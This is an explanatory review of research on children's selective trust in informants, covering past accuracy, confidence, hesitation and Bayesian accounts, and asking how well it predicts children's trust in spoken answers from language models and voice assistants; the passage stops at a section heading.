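# Does research on children's selective trust in people predict how they will trust spoken answers from a language model?

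## What is selective trust, and what would count as predicting trust in a language model?

Selective trust is the tendency to believe or consult some sources more than others because of cues about them, such as who was right before, who sounds sure or who is familiar. Developmental psychologists have studied it in children for two decades, mostly with people as the sources, but children now ask machines questions too. Suppose a six-year-old asks a smart speaker how many hearts an octopus has. A pleasant voice immediately answers that it has two, one for each side of its body. The answer is clear and complete, but it is wrong, because an octopus has three. The child has never seen inside an octopus, hears no different answer from anyone else, and has no earlier answers from the speaker to judge it by.

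### Why children depend on testimony

Psychologists use "informant" for any source that tells a child something the child has not observed, and "testimony" for what the informant says when the child takes it as a reason for belief. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, point out that young children learn most of what they know from other people, by listening to them or watching them, and that this leaves children open to error when those people lie or are mistaken. Children cannot check much of this testimony for themselves. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* gives the examples of a child hearing that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, or that chlorophyll makes plants green.

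Even learning a word takes trust. In an example from *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, someone points to an unfamiliar flower and calls it a sobralia. To conclude that "sobralia" names that kind of flower, the listener has to assume that the speaker is competent and honest.

Children are trusting, but they do not believe everyone equally. They use epistemic cues, such as past accuracy or hesitation, which bear on what the informant knows. They also use social cues, such as a familiar face or a local accent, which affect trust without showing knowledge. From about the age of four, children tend to put knowledge ahead of social appeal when the two conflict, according to a meta-analysis summarised in *Development of strategic social information seeking* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2021).

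### The two standard tasks

Most of the evidence comes from the conflicting-informants task. In Schütte and colleagues' version for five-year-olds, a child watches two women on a screen name familiar things. One woman names everything correctly, while the other calls a car a ball and a dog an apple. Two unfamiliar objects then appear, and each woman calls a different one the "Toma". The experimenter checks that the child remembers who claimed what, then asks which object is the Toma. The child has only the women's claims to go on, so a preference for one object shows a preference for the woman who named it. If children were guessing, they would side with each woman half the time.

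The conditions make the task easier for the child, who has just seen the two records side by side, and the records are almost as different as they could be. Schütte and colleagues also left out seven children who could not keep track of who had said what.

Blakey and colleagues describe two standard questions that researchers use in this task. In an "ask" question, the child chooses which informant to consult before hearing their claims. In an "endorse" question, the child has heard the claims and chooses which one to accept. In the kitchen example, the ask question corresponds to whether the child turns to the speaker or to a parent, and the endorse question to whether the child then believes the claim about the two hearts.

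Children may ask one person for help without favoring that person's answers. Baer, Malik and Odic (2021), in *Are children’s judgments of another’s accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, showed children pairs of contestants copying shapes, one of whom always came closer to the right size. In the second of their four experiments, seven-year-olds picked the more accurate contestant as the winner 86% of the time and chose to ask her for help 80% of the time. When the two contestants then made conflicting drawings of a shape the children could not see, the same children endorsed hers only 49% of the time, no better than chance. That question may have seemed odd because the shape was hidden, which the experimenter blamed on a computer glitch, and Baer and colleagues note that a meta-analysis of similar studies found children endorsing accurate informants quite reliably.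 Still, a study that measures only whom children ask cannot show whose answers they accept.

Making children choose between two informants prevents a child who likes to agree with adults from simply saying yes to everything. But the child also cannot reject both informants, so the result ranks them without showing how much the child trusts either. The ranking may also be unstable. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, a study of whether people trust a teacher or the internet, cites work in which the same children answered inconsistently from one occasion to the next and the order of presentation affected their choices. Group averages from this task are more reliable than predictions about a particular child.

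A single-informant task, in which one person speaks and the child accepts or rejects the claim, is closer to a child hearing a language model's answer in the kitchen. St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Truth*, showed five nesting dolls to 144 children aged five to seven and asked which was the heaviest. Every child pointed to the biggest. The experimenter then said, falsely, that the smallest was the heaviest, and asked again. This time 87% of the children who heard a local accent and 86% of those who heard a foreign one pointed to the smallest doll. Accent often sways children when they have to choose between two speakers, but with only one speaker it made no difference to their first answer after the claim.

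The experimenter then left for a minute, with the dolls in reach. While she was gone, 86 of the children lifted the smallest doll and at least one other, which was enough to find out that the claim was false. Only 28 of those 86 told her so when she came back and asked if they had anything to say. Some of what looks like belief in these tasks is probably politeness, or reluctance to contradict an adult. Children may not feel the same way about contradicting a loudspeaker, so equal acceptance rates for a person and a machine could have different causes.

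### Calibration and discrimination

Neither task, in its usual form, measures whether a child trusts a source the right amount. A child's trust can be right or wrong in two ways. Calibration means that how far the child trusts a source matches how often the source is right. Discrimination means that the child accepts the source's right answers more often than its wrong ones.

Take a source that is right on 80 of 100 questions, and five children who hear all 100 answers.

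| What the child does | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | about 64 | about 16 | 80% |
| Accepts 80 answers, with some eye for errors | 72 | 8 | 80% |
| Accepts only the 80 right answers | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Accepts only 40 answers, all of them right | 40 | 0 | 40% |

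The three children in the middle rows are equally well calibrated, since each accepts 80% of what an 80% accurate source says, but they end up with about 16, 8 and 0 false beliefs. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. The child who accepts answers at random scores 80% minus 80%, or zero. The child who notices some errors scores 90% minus 40%, or 50 points, and the child who accepts only right answers scores 100. The child in the last row discriminates fairly well but is badly calibrated, because that child rejects 40 true answers.

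Calibration is less useful without discrimination, the ability to tell true answers from false ones. Compared with the child who believes everything, the child who accepts answers at random avoids about 4 false answers but also rejects about 16 true ones. Knowing that a source is wrong one time in five doesn't tell the child which answers are false, but it does help if it leads the child to be less certain of the answers or to check the ones that matter.

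The usual conflicting-informants task can't show this distinction, because one informant has always been right and the other always wrong, so a child who picks the better informant also picks the better answer. When there is a single source that is right most of the time, judging the source and judging an answer are separate skills. A child could know very well how reliable the kitchen speaker is and still not realize that the octopus answer was wrong.

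### Spoken language models and who uses them

A scripted voice assistant recognises a question and reads out an answer that somebody wrote in advance or that it retrieved from a database or web page. A spoken language model composes a new answer each time and delivers it in a synthetic voice. It can reply to questions nobody prepared for and carry on a conversation. It can also produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or made up, where a scripted assistant would more often have said that it did not know. Most studies of children and talking devices before 2025 used scripted assistants. Companies have begun using language models to run household speakers that used to run on scripts, so a device's appearance is now a poor guide to which kind it is.

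AI use is widespread among older children. Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator (*Talking to machines*, 2026). Of these children, 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The share rose with age, from 64% of those aged 10 to 12 to 86% of those aged 13 to 15 and 89% of those aged 16 and 17. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI (*Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation*, 2026).

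American figures are similar. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey by a nonprofit that studies children's media, put chatbot use at 58% among 9- to 12-year-olds. A separate survey from the same organisation, which appeared in October, put it at nearly half. That survey, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found use among 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds.

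Herbert and colleagues count an assistant whether the child types or talks to it, and they leave out Alexa and Siri, so 78% is not the share of children who listen to spoken answers. The youngest children surveyed were also eight, nine or ten, depending on the survey, while much of the research on selective trust is on children aged three to seven.

Evidence on six-year-olds is thinner and comes from parents. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* (May 2025), 36% of US parents with a child aged five to seven said the child used a voice assistant, and 3% said the child used an AI chatbot. For children aged 11 and 12, the figures were 53% and 15%. A year later, a commercial poll, Morning Consult's *Gen Alpha 2026 Media and Entertainment Trends* (2026), found that 31% of parents of children aged 12 and under, including toddlers, said their child had used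 a chatbot for homework or learning in the past three months. Growth over the year may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it, and the higher figure is best treated with suspicion.

Toys may introduce younger children to spoken language models before chatbots do. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) advised parents not to give AI toys with voice-based interaction to children aged five and under. In its poll of 1,004 parents of children up to the age of eight, nearly half had bought an AI-enabled toy or device for their children or thought about it (SSRS, *How parents view AI enabled toys for young children*). Because this figure combines parents who bought one with those who only considered it, it gives little indication of how many children have such a toy.

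### Three things the research on people might predict

The most modest prediction is that cues that raise or lower children's trust in a person, such as past accuracy, confidence or familiarity, will have the same effect on their trust in a talking machine. Researchers can test this by replacing one or both informants in the standard task with a device and keeping everything else the same. A positive result would mean that children apply similar rules to people and machines, but it would not show how much they trust the machine overall.

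That overall level depends heavily on the prior, the trust a child brings to a source before seeing it perform. The test is how often children accept a machine's first answers, compared with an unfamiliar adult's. A few survey results suggest that the prior for AI may be high, though the surveys cover older children or rely on parents. Only 35% of the 9- to 17-year-olds in the March survey by Common Sense Media knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones. In the Morning Consult poll, 78% of parents said their child understands that AI tools can be wrong, and 68% said their child trusts information from AI without questioning it. A child may know that AI makes mistakes and still accept each answer without questioning it.

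Calibration is the hardest of the three to predict, and it matters most for the child. To measure it, researchers need to have the child accept or reject each of a series of answers from a source whose accuracy rate is known. The same data would show discrimination. Research on people could be entirely correct about cues and still mislead about calibration, because children can use a source's record of accuracy only if they know it. A child who would stop trusting an inaccurate informant within minutes in the laboratory may go on trusting the kitchen speaker for years if nobody points out its errors.

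## How do children use an informant's record of accuracy?

From about age four, children who have just heard one person name things correctly and another name them wrongly tend to believe the accurate person when the two disagree about something new. Many researchers have repeated this result since 2004. It shows that children can use a record of accuracy when an experimenter presents one over a few minutes. Psychologists still disagree about how children use the record, and about how far the skill extends to a single speaker whom nobody contradicts.

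### The founding experiments

*Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) reports an early version of the conflicting-informants task with three- and four-year-olds. Children who could say which of the two speakers had been reliable later preferred that speaker's names for new objects.

Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested 119 three- and four-year-olds in three experiments. After one informant had named three familiar objects correctly and another had named them incorrectly, four-year-olds expected the accurate informant to be right again, chose to ask that informant about new objects and accepted the names they heard. Three-year-olds did none of this reliably. In an experiment where the poor informant admitted to not knowing the names instead of giving wrong ones, both age groups preferred the informant who knew them. Children's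 preference also extended to what the informants conveyed about how to use new objects.

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, repeated the comparison between an accurate and an inaccurate speaker. They showed 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds films of two women naming four familiar objects. The inaccurate woman called a spoon a duck and a brush a plate. The children then saw four unfamiliar objects, including a toilet flapper and a sprinkler head. Four-year-olds chose to ask the accurate woman 84% of the time and accepted her names 88% of the time. Three-year-olds chose to ask her 70% of the time and accepted her names 67% of the time.

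Small changes to the procedure may explain why three-year-olds did better in this study than in Koenig and Harris's. Pasquini and colleagues referred to each woman by the color of her shirt, kept the women in the same positions throughout and used four familiar objects instead of three. Part of the younger children's difficulty may be keeping track of who is who.

Koenig and Harris had suggested instead that three-year-olds may not know what to make of a speaker who is sincerely wrong, because they often do not grasp that people can believe false things. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by showing each child a crayon box that held birthday candles and asking what a friend who had never looked inside would expect to find there. After accounting for age, they found that children's scores on this test did not predict their selective trust. Even the 18 children who got all of the test's questions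 wrong gave answers favoring the accurate woman on an average of 7 questions out of 10. So children can apparently avoid an inaccurate informant without understanding false beliefs.

### How many errors children tolerate

Few people are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied the error rates. A child who trusts anyone with at least one right answer would see no difference between a woman who got all four objects right and a woman who got only one right. If a child instead distrusts anyone who makes any error, a woman with a single error would seem no better than one who got everything wrong. A child would have to keep some kind of count to prefer the more accurate woman in every pairing.

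| Answers about four familiar objects | Three-year-olds accepting the better woman's names | Four-year-olds accepting the better woman's names |
|---|---|---|
| All right against all wrong | 67% | 88% |
| All right against one right | 68% | 80% |
| Three right against all wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Three right against one right | no better than chance | better than chance |

The bottom row comes from a second experiment with different children. Four-year-olds behaved as if they were keeping count, although in that hardest pairing they showed no preference when choosing whom to ask. Three-year-olds seemed to distrust anyone who had made an error. When the experimenter asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, some of them objected because they thought neither was good.

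The conclusion about three-year-olds is weaker than the table suggests. The first experiment included only about 20 of them, and a direct comparison of the pairings found no reliable effect of error rate at either age. When three-year-olds chose whom to ask, they picked the more accurate woman 61% of the time in the pairing they were reported to fail and 65% in the one they were reported to pass. The second experiment gives the conclusion some support, because a new group of three-year-olds again performed at chance when choosing between an informant with three right answers and one with none. It is fairly safe to say that younger children find mixed records hard, but it is a guess that they reject any informant who makes a single error.

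In one pairing with mixed records, both women gave a wrong name for the same familiar object. For instance, one called a ball a cookie and the other called it a dog. Most children still gave the right name. Eleven children across the two experiments accepted one of the false names, generally the one from the woman who had been right about the other objects, because her good record outweighed what they could see for themselves.

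### How long the preference lasts

Children can form a preference for an accurate informant within minutes and keep it for at least a week. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, showed 44 children a film in which one woman named four objects correctly and another named all four wrongly. They then tested the children with new objects immediately, a day later and a week later, without giving any more evidence about either woman. Four-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's names 80% of the time immediately, 83% after a day and 78% after a week. For three-year-olds, the figures were 78%, 71% and 67%.

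Each session also included questions about which woman was better at naming things, and these could have reminded children who had been accurate. In a second experiment, with 42 children, Corriveau and Harris held those questions back until the end. Children still preferred the accurate woman after four days and after a week. They had apparently formed a lasting opinion of the inaccurate woman, since they would have had no reason to avoid her a week later if they had blamed her errors on one odd session.

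### Accuracy against social cues

Outside the laboratory, the person who knows most may be unfamiliar or unfriendly. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, combined 88 experiments from 51 studies of children aged three to six. When informants differed only in knowledge or only in social characteristics, children favored the more knowledgeable or more appealing informant, with medium-to-large effects. When a knowledgeable informant with negative social characteristics was paired with a more appealing but less knowledgeable one, children aged four to six preferred the knowledgeable informant's claims, but three-year-olds showed no preference for them.

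An earlier review, Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, gives separate effect sizes for ages three and four. The measure, d, is here how far children's choices lie from chance, divided by the spread of those choices. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In the shape-copying experiments by Baer and colleagues, six-year-olds asked the better contestant for help 68% of the time (d = 0.58), and seven-year-olds did so 80% of the time (d = 1.22).

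| Tong, Wang and Li's median effect of past accuracy | Whom children ask | Whose answer they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Age three | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Age four | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| With social cues interfering | −0.03 | −0.17 |

The median in the bottom row is near zero, which means no overall preference for the accurate informant. Older preschoolers could still be putting knowledge first, if younger children followed the appealing speaker and the two groups offset each other. However, the change at four may be less sharp than it sounds. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, point out that when knowledge and social cues conflicted in the 2020 meta-analysis, children showed no overall preference in whom they asked, and the effect of age was marginal.

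Sobel and Finiasz analyzed 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 children, mostly aged two to five. Older children were better at choosing whom to ask, but not reliably better at choosing whose answer to accept. This differs from the age effect in the meta-analysis by Tong, Wang and Danovitch. Sobel and Finiasz included studies with a single informant, which the meta-analysis left out, and treated age as continuous instead of sorting children into age groups. They suggest that choosing whom to ask is harder for young children because it requires them to think about who knows what, while accepting a name only requires them to settle on a word for the object.

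Their analysis also gives some reason to trust the basic effect. Small studies did not produce stronger results than large ones, as they often do when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Results also did not clearly differ between live people, videos, photographs and puppets, though few studies used live people for the ask question.

Meanness can still make children less willing to rely on an accurate informant after the age of four. *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, a study of 134 children, found that seven-year-olds took account of the task when choosing between informants who differed in niceness and accuracy. Five-year-olds were less willing to learn from a mean informant. Confidence interferes less with children's use of accuracy, at least when the two conflict directly. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), preschoolers tended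 to side with a hesitant speaker who had been right over a confident one who had been wrong.

### Whether children follow a stranger

In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) gave 120 kindergarten children something closer to a real decision than naming toilet parts for an experimenter, which has few consequences. A research assistant played with a child in a classroom, then left to take a phone call. A minute later a stranger came in, joined the game and claimed to know the child's parents, giving either their correct names or wrong ones. The stranger then invited the child out to a car to collect a gift. Each combination of age, stranger and information had about 15 children.

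| Children who left with the stranger | Stranger gave the right names | Stranger gave wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 3–4, female stranger | 69% | 57% |
| Aged 5–6, female stranger | 47% | 7% |
| Aged 3–4, male stranger | 47% | 73% |
| Aged 5–6, male stranger | 27% | 7% |

Accuracy clearly mattered to the older children when the stranger was a woman. Seven out of 15 went with her when she got the names right, and only one out of 15 when she got them wrong. When the stranger was a man, four went with him when he was right and one when he was wrong, a difference too small to show much. The younger children did not reliably take accuracy into account with either stranger, even though three-year-olds in the laboratory can tell an accurate informant from an inaccurate one and remember the difference for a week. One obvious difference is that the children in the classroom met only one stranger,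 so they had no better informant to compare.

A stranger who claims to know a child's mother but gets her name wrong is probably lying, so a child who refuses to leave with him may be judging his honesty rather than his knowledge. All 34 children who refused to go with the man had also been taught not to leave with strangers, compared with 6 of the 23 who went.

### Knowledge, general impressions or both

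A child may avoid the woman who called a spoon a duck because the child infers that someone who does not know common words probably does not know rare ones. Or the child may have formed a general bad impression of her, which would lead the child to doubt her on everything. A third possibility, the attentional account, is that a speaker whose words match what the child sees holds the child's attention better, so the child remembers her new words without having formed any opinion of her.

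The evidence from five-year-olds counts against the attentional account. In part of their experiment, Schütte and colleagues reversed the usual order, so that children heard two women give the same new name to different objects before learning which woman was reliable. Any difference in attention that arose after the children learned this could not have affected how well they learned the names. Yet 69% chose the object that the reliable woman had named. Of the 29 children who did so, 16 explained their choice by mentioning how well the women had named things.

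Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, used eye tracking and also found that five-year-olds based their choices on the reliability of a particular person. Two-year-olds in the study showed no selective trust, although they managed similar word-learning tasks that did not require them to judge a speaker.

An inference about knowledge is harder to separate from a general impression, because in the standard task both would lead children to trust the same woman. Giving each informant a different strength can separate them. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe an experiment in which children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. From the age of three, children in studies like this go to the namer for a name and to the fixer for a repair. A general impression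 could not produce that pattern, since both people make a good impression.

*The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* also supports the inference about knowledge. In its first study, one character spoke only in tautologies, which are true whatever the facts, while the other made informative statements that the children could not check. The tautological character had a perfect record, but by the age of five, children consistently preferred to ask and believe the informative one because they wanted an informant who knew something.

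But children also judge how much people know by traits that have little to do with knowledge. Hermes and colleagues note that young children expect nice people to be smart and smart people to be nice. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) showed preschoolers cartoon videos of two teachers. One praised children and gave them gifts, while the other made neutral comments. Neither teacher had any record of naming things, but the preschoolers preferred the generous teacher as a source of names for new objects. This preference was strongest in the youngest class. It seems to come from a good general impression of the teacher, though Tang and colleagues also consider that children may think a teacher who rewards good work is competent at recognizing it.

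Hermes and colleagues explain the mixed evidence with a dual-process account. Children may use quick rules of thumb, or they may reason more slowly, comparing what each informant is good at with what the task requires. *Children's Selective Trust in the Perspectives of Dual-Process Model*, a review, lists two rules of thumb from earlier work: trust people in general, and trust whichever person seems better. It adds a third, in which children link an informant's surface features with how that informant behaved before.

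The dual-process account fits the evidence better than either of the simpler ones, since the same age group can show both kinds of behavior. It is also harder to disprove, because researchers can attribute sensible choices to reasoning and poor ones to a shortcut. To test the account, they have to predict which situations will lead to which kind of thinking. The standard task cannot test it, because both kinds of thinking lead to the same choice.

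### Accuracy as a running count

Sobel and Finiasz describe another account, which Sobel developed with Tamar Kushnir, in which children treat what people tell them as data, check it against what they already know, and judge the informant accordingly. A simple version of this idea uses Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence.

Let p be the share of an informant's answers that are right. The child does not know p but starts with a prior. A Beta distribution can express it with two numbers, a and b, which work like right and wrong answers the child has already counted. It gives each value of p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. With Beta(1,1), every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. When the informant gives r right answers and w wrong ones, the child multiplies the weights by pʳ(1 − p)ʷ, the probability of hearing that series of answers. The result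 is a new Beta distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + w in place of b. Its average is the accuracy the child should expect from the next answer:

expected accuracy = (a + r) / (a + b + r + w)

With a Beta(1,1) prior, the estimated chance that an informant's next answer will be right is (1 + 4) / (2 + 4), or 5/6, after four right answers and 1/6 after four wrong ones. Neither estimate reaches certainty, because four answers are not much evidence.

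The same numbers give how sure a child should be when the two informants disagree and one of them must be right. The chance that the accurate woman is right and the other wrong is 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36, and the chance of the reverse is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The child should therefore be 25/26, or about 96%, sure of the accurate woman's answer. In Pasquini and colleagues' other pairings, the figure is 91% for all right against one right, 91% for three right against all wrong, and 80% for three right against one right. Four-year-olds accepted the better woman's names 88%, 80% and 80% of the time in the first three of these four pairings, so their rates were lower than predicted but fell in the same order. This comparison assumes that children choose in proportion to how sure they are. A child who always chose the answer more likely to be right would choose the more accurate woman every time.

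The formula fits three-year-olds less well. It gives the same figure when a woman who got every name right is paired with one who got one right as when a woman who got three right is paired with one who got none right. But three-year-olds accepted the better woman's names 68% of the time in the first pairing and 50% in the second. The tautological character is a bigger problem. If the child counts each tautology as a right answer, that character's expected accuracy rises with every sentence, while an informant whose claims nobody can check stays at 1/2. The formula therefore favors the tautological character, whom children avoided. A better model would have to track what an informant knows, which a count of true sentences indicates only roughly.

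The formula also leaves out the order of the answers, so an informant who starts badly and improves gets the same score as one who starts well and declines. Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that people's reliability is likely to change over time, so children need to keep updating their assessments. An informant's latest answers may therefore deserve more weight than older ones.

On the other hand, the formula accounts well for trust in familiar people. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, raise the possibility that children build up a "deep reservoir of trust" in people they know, which a few errors would hardly lower. If a child has counted 200 right answers from a teacher, four wrong ones lower the teacher's expected accuracy from about 99.5% to 97.6%. The same four errors lower a stranger's expected accuracy from 50% to 17%.

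### Subtle errors and lone informants

Children can count only the errors they notice. In most of these experiments the errors are obvious, because experimenters choose objects that every child can name. When Baer and colleagues combined their four experiments, with 374 children aged four to seven, they found much weaker results for informants who differed only in how far off they were. Four-year-olds picked the more accurate contestant as the winner 49% of the time, chose to ask that contestant 51% of the time and accepted that contestant's answers 46% of the time, all close to chance. Among seven-year-olds, the figures were 88%, 80% and 59%. Four-year-olds who notice when a woman calls a brush a plate may not notice when one source is only somewhat less accurate than another.

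The standard task also gives children a better informant to turn to. When there is only one speaker, young children often keep believing that person after errors. Mou and colleagues cite an experiment in which three-year-olds kept following a person's directions to a hidden object after eight wrong ones. Vikram Jaswal and colleagues argued in 2010 that young children have "a specific, highly robust bias to trust testimony", and that selectivity develops later. Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu found in 2014 that preschoolers who had met two informants contradicting each other learned selectively from the accurate one, while those who had met only one informant relied on that person even after errors.

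Sobel and Finiasz doubt that this finding holds generally, though they do not dispute the finding itself. Across the studies in their analysis, two- and three-year-olds did better than chance when they had only one informant to track, and better than children of the same age who had to track several. Some of that advantage could come from conditions in which the lone informant was accurate, because a child who believes everything would also respond correctly in those conditions.

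Schmid and colleagues raise another difficulty. In experiments, toddlers who meet a reliable speaker tend to learn new words better than toddlers who meet an unreliable one, but perhaps only because it is confusing to hear an adult call familiar things by the wrong names. Schmid and colleagues also point to two studies in which preschoolers met both kinds of speaker and then heard a new word from only one of them. With no competing claim from the other speaker, the children accepted the word whether or not the speaker had been reliable.

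Trusting a lone informant by default can be reasonable. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in the eighteenth century that trust is a natural part of social life, and where most speakers tell the truth, a child who believes them will mostly form true beliefs. Under the formula, a trusting start can outweigh several errors. Suppose a child begins with Beta(18,2), as if earlier speakers had given 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The child then expects a new speaker to be right 90% of the time. Four wrong answers reduce this to 18/24, or 75%, and eight reduce it to 18/28, or 64%. The speaker is still more likely to be right than wrong, so it makes sense to accept the next claim if nobody offers a different answer.

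The same child would trust selectively if a second, more accurate informant were available. After four right answers, the child would expect the second informant to be right 22/24 (92%) of the time, and when the two disagreed, the child should be about 79% sure that the second was right. Preschoolers accept the accurate woman's names at rates close to this. The same way of reasoning can therefore produce both selective trust between two people and stubborn trust in one.

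This defense of default trust starts from Beta(18,2), which implies that speakers differ little in reliability and that a run of errors is mostly bad luck. That is reasonable for ordinary slips, but not for an adult who calls a spoon a duck. Young children may keep agreeing with such an adult for other reasons, such as difficulty holding back a response to what they have just heard, or the reluctance to contradict an adult that probably kept many children quiet about the nesting dolls. Enough errors should eventually overcome a trusting prior, whereas children who agree out of politeness should stop as soon as they can answer in private.

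It is also unclear whether children trust anything that talks by default, or only people. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds each dealt with a single informant. They generally trusted a person even after the person made errors, but they took past accuracy into account when the informant was a voice assistant or a robot.

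## How do children use confidence, hesitation and fluency?

A child meeting a new speaker doesn't know how accurate that person has been, but can hear how sure they sound from the first answer. From about age four, children generally trust a confident speaker over a hesitant one. The preference is moderate, and children learn only gradually that some people sound sure without good reason. They take even longer to give a speaker credit for being unsure when nobody could know the answer.

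Speakers show how sure they are through their words, their manner (tone of voice, facial expression and gestures) and disfluencies such as "uh" and "um". Most experiments with children combine words and manner, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Words such as "know", "think" and "guess"

A hedge is a phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) describes early studies by Moore and colleagues in which two puppets disagreed about which box held some candy. The puppets took turns making the more certain statement over twelve trials, and children never learned who had been right. Four- and five-year-olds mostly followed whichever puppet used the stronger word on that trial, such as "know" instead of the hedge "think".

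Jaswal and Malone (2007) reported that three-year-olds, too, were less likely to trust a speaker who expressed uncertainty, for example by saying "I think". But children this age do not always use the cue, even when it is very plain. In *Developmental shifts in children’s and adults’ use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) showed three-year-olds a machine that played music when the right block was on top. A woman told some of them that she had played with the blocks a lot and really knew which one was better. She told others that she had never played with them, had no idea and was just going to guess. Overall, 85% of the children tried the block she recommended, with no clear difference between the two groups. With only 20 children in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Adults in a similar task chose the recommended block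 97% of the time when the informant claimed to know and 79% when she was guessing.

Four-year-olds heard two women recommend different blocks. One woman said she was sure and the other said she was guessing, and about 72% of the children chose the block recommended by the woman who said she was sure. In another group, both women said they were sure, and about 79% of the children chose the first speaker's block. Speaking order therefore swayed four-year-olds about as much as confidence did.

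### Manner

Children respond to a confident manner before they can follow much of what people say about their own knowledge. Birch, Akmal and Frampton found in 2010 that two-year-olds were more likely to copy a person with confident body language than one who looked uncertain.

Juteau and colleagues did not find this effect when they tested 72 two- and three-year-olds with a single man on video. He played with unfamiliar toys, either nodding and looking satisfied or shrugging and looking puzzled. The children then spent more time with the toys he had used than with other toys, so they had paid attention to him. But on average they copied 2.16 of his four actions when he was confident and 1.80 when he was hesitant, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is possibly because the children had nobody to compare him with, since young children also rely less on an informant's record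 of errors when there is only one informant.

But having two speakers to compare did not help much. In another part of the experiment, 67 children of the same age heard one woman name objects confidently and another name them hesitantly. The children agreed with the confident woman 69% of the time on the first question but only 55% of the time across all five questions, which was not reliably better than chance.

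Four- and five-year-olds did much better. One woman would say something like "Oh I know, that's a heem!" with a raised finger and a satisfied look, while the other shrugged and guessed that it was a bloof, her voice rising as if asking a question. The 51 children in this experiment accepted the name the confident woman gave 73% of the time. Because her words and gestures were confident too, the result does not show whether her voice alone would have been enough.

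### Confidence in an answer or in a person

A child who hears someone speak confidently could conclude that the speaker knows that particular answer or knows a lot in general. To find out which, Juteau and colleagues had the two women name pictures of familiar objects before the test, keeping the pictures out of the children's sight so that they could not check the names. The women then swapped their confident and hesitant manners for about half of the four- and five-year-olds.

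The swap made little difference. Children sided with the currently confident woman 75% of the time when she had been confident all along and 71% when she had been hesitant before. In a later experiment with 41 children, the experimenter read out the women's answers in a neutral voice, so past confidence was the only cue. The children chose the previously confident woman's answer 50% of the time. They were no more likely to say that she knew a lot about bugs or about stars and planets, though more of them wanted to play with her. Most still remembered which woman had been confident, so forgetting does not explain the result.

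Preschoolers therefore seem to treat confidence mainly as information about the answer they are hearing. This gives them some protection against trusting a person on one subject because that person sounded confident about another. But it may make them less likely to remember that a person's confidence has proved worthless. Children vary a good deal in how strongly they prefer confident informants, and a child's preference is only moderately stable over time, according to earlier work that Gelpí and colleagues cite.

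### "Uh" and "um"

Toddlers use disfluencies, such as "uh", to predict what a speaker will mention next. *Toddlers use speech disfluencies to predict speakers' referential intentions* (Kidd, White and Aslin, 2011) tracked the eye movements of children aged about two and a half as they looked at pairs of objects on a screen. One object was familiar, such as a ball, and the other was invented and had an invented name, such as "gorp". A recorded voice first named the familiar object, so that it was no longer new to the conversation. The voice then told the child to look at one of the two objects, either fluently or with an "uh" before the name.

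Scientific American reports that when children heard "the, uh", they looked significantly more at the unfamiliar object for the next two seconds, before the voice named an object. When the sentence was fluent, they favored neither object. *What's New to You?* explains that people often hesitate when they have trouble finding a word or planning a sentence. An "uh" therefore suggests that something harder to name is coming.

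The gorp was harder to name because it was unfamiliar and nobody had mentioned it yet. Later experiments tested these factors separately. According to *Five-Year-Olds’ and Adults’ Use of Paralinguistic Cues to Overcome Referential Uncertainty*, two- and three-year-olds expect a disfluent speaker to refer to something not yet mentioned, but not to something unfamiliar. Adults do expect something unfamiliar. *What's New to You?* reports that preschoolers interpret a disfluency according to who is talking, considering whether the object is new to that person and not just to themselves.

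These eye-tracking findings show what children expect to hear, not whether they believe it. A toddler who looks at the gorp on hearing "uh" has made a good guess about the next word but may have no doubt that the object is called a gorp. Kidd said the team did not know whether the children were reasoning about the speaker's intentions. It therefore remains unclear whether fluency, without any other sign of confidence, makes young children more likely to believe an answer.

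### Why confidence is evidence

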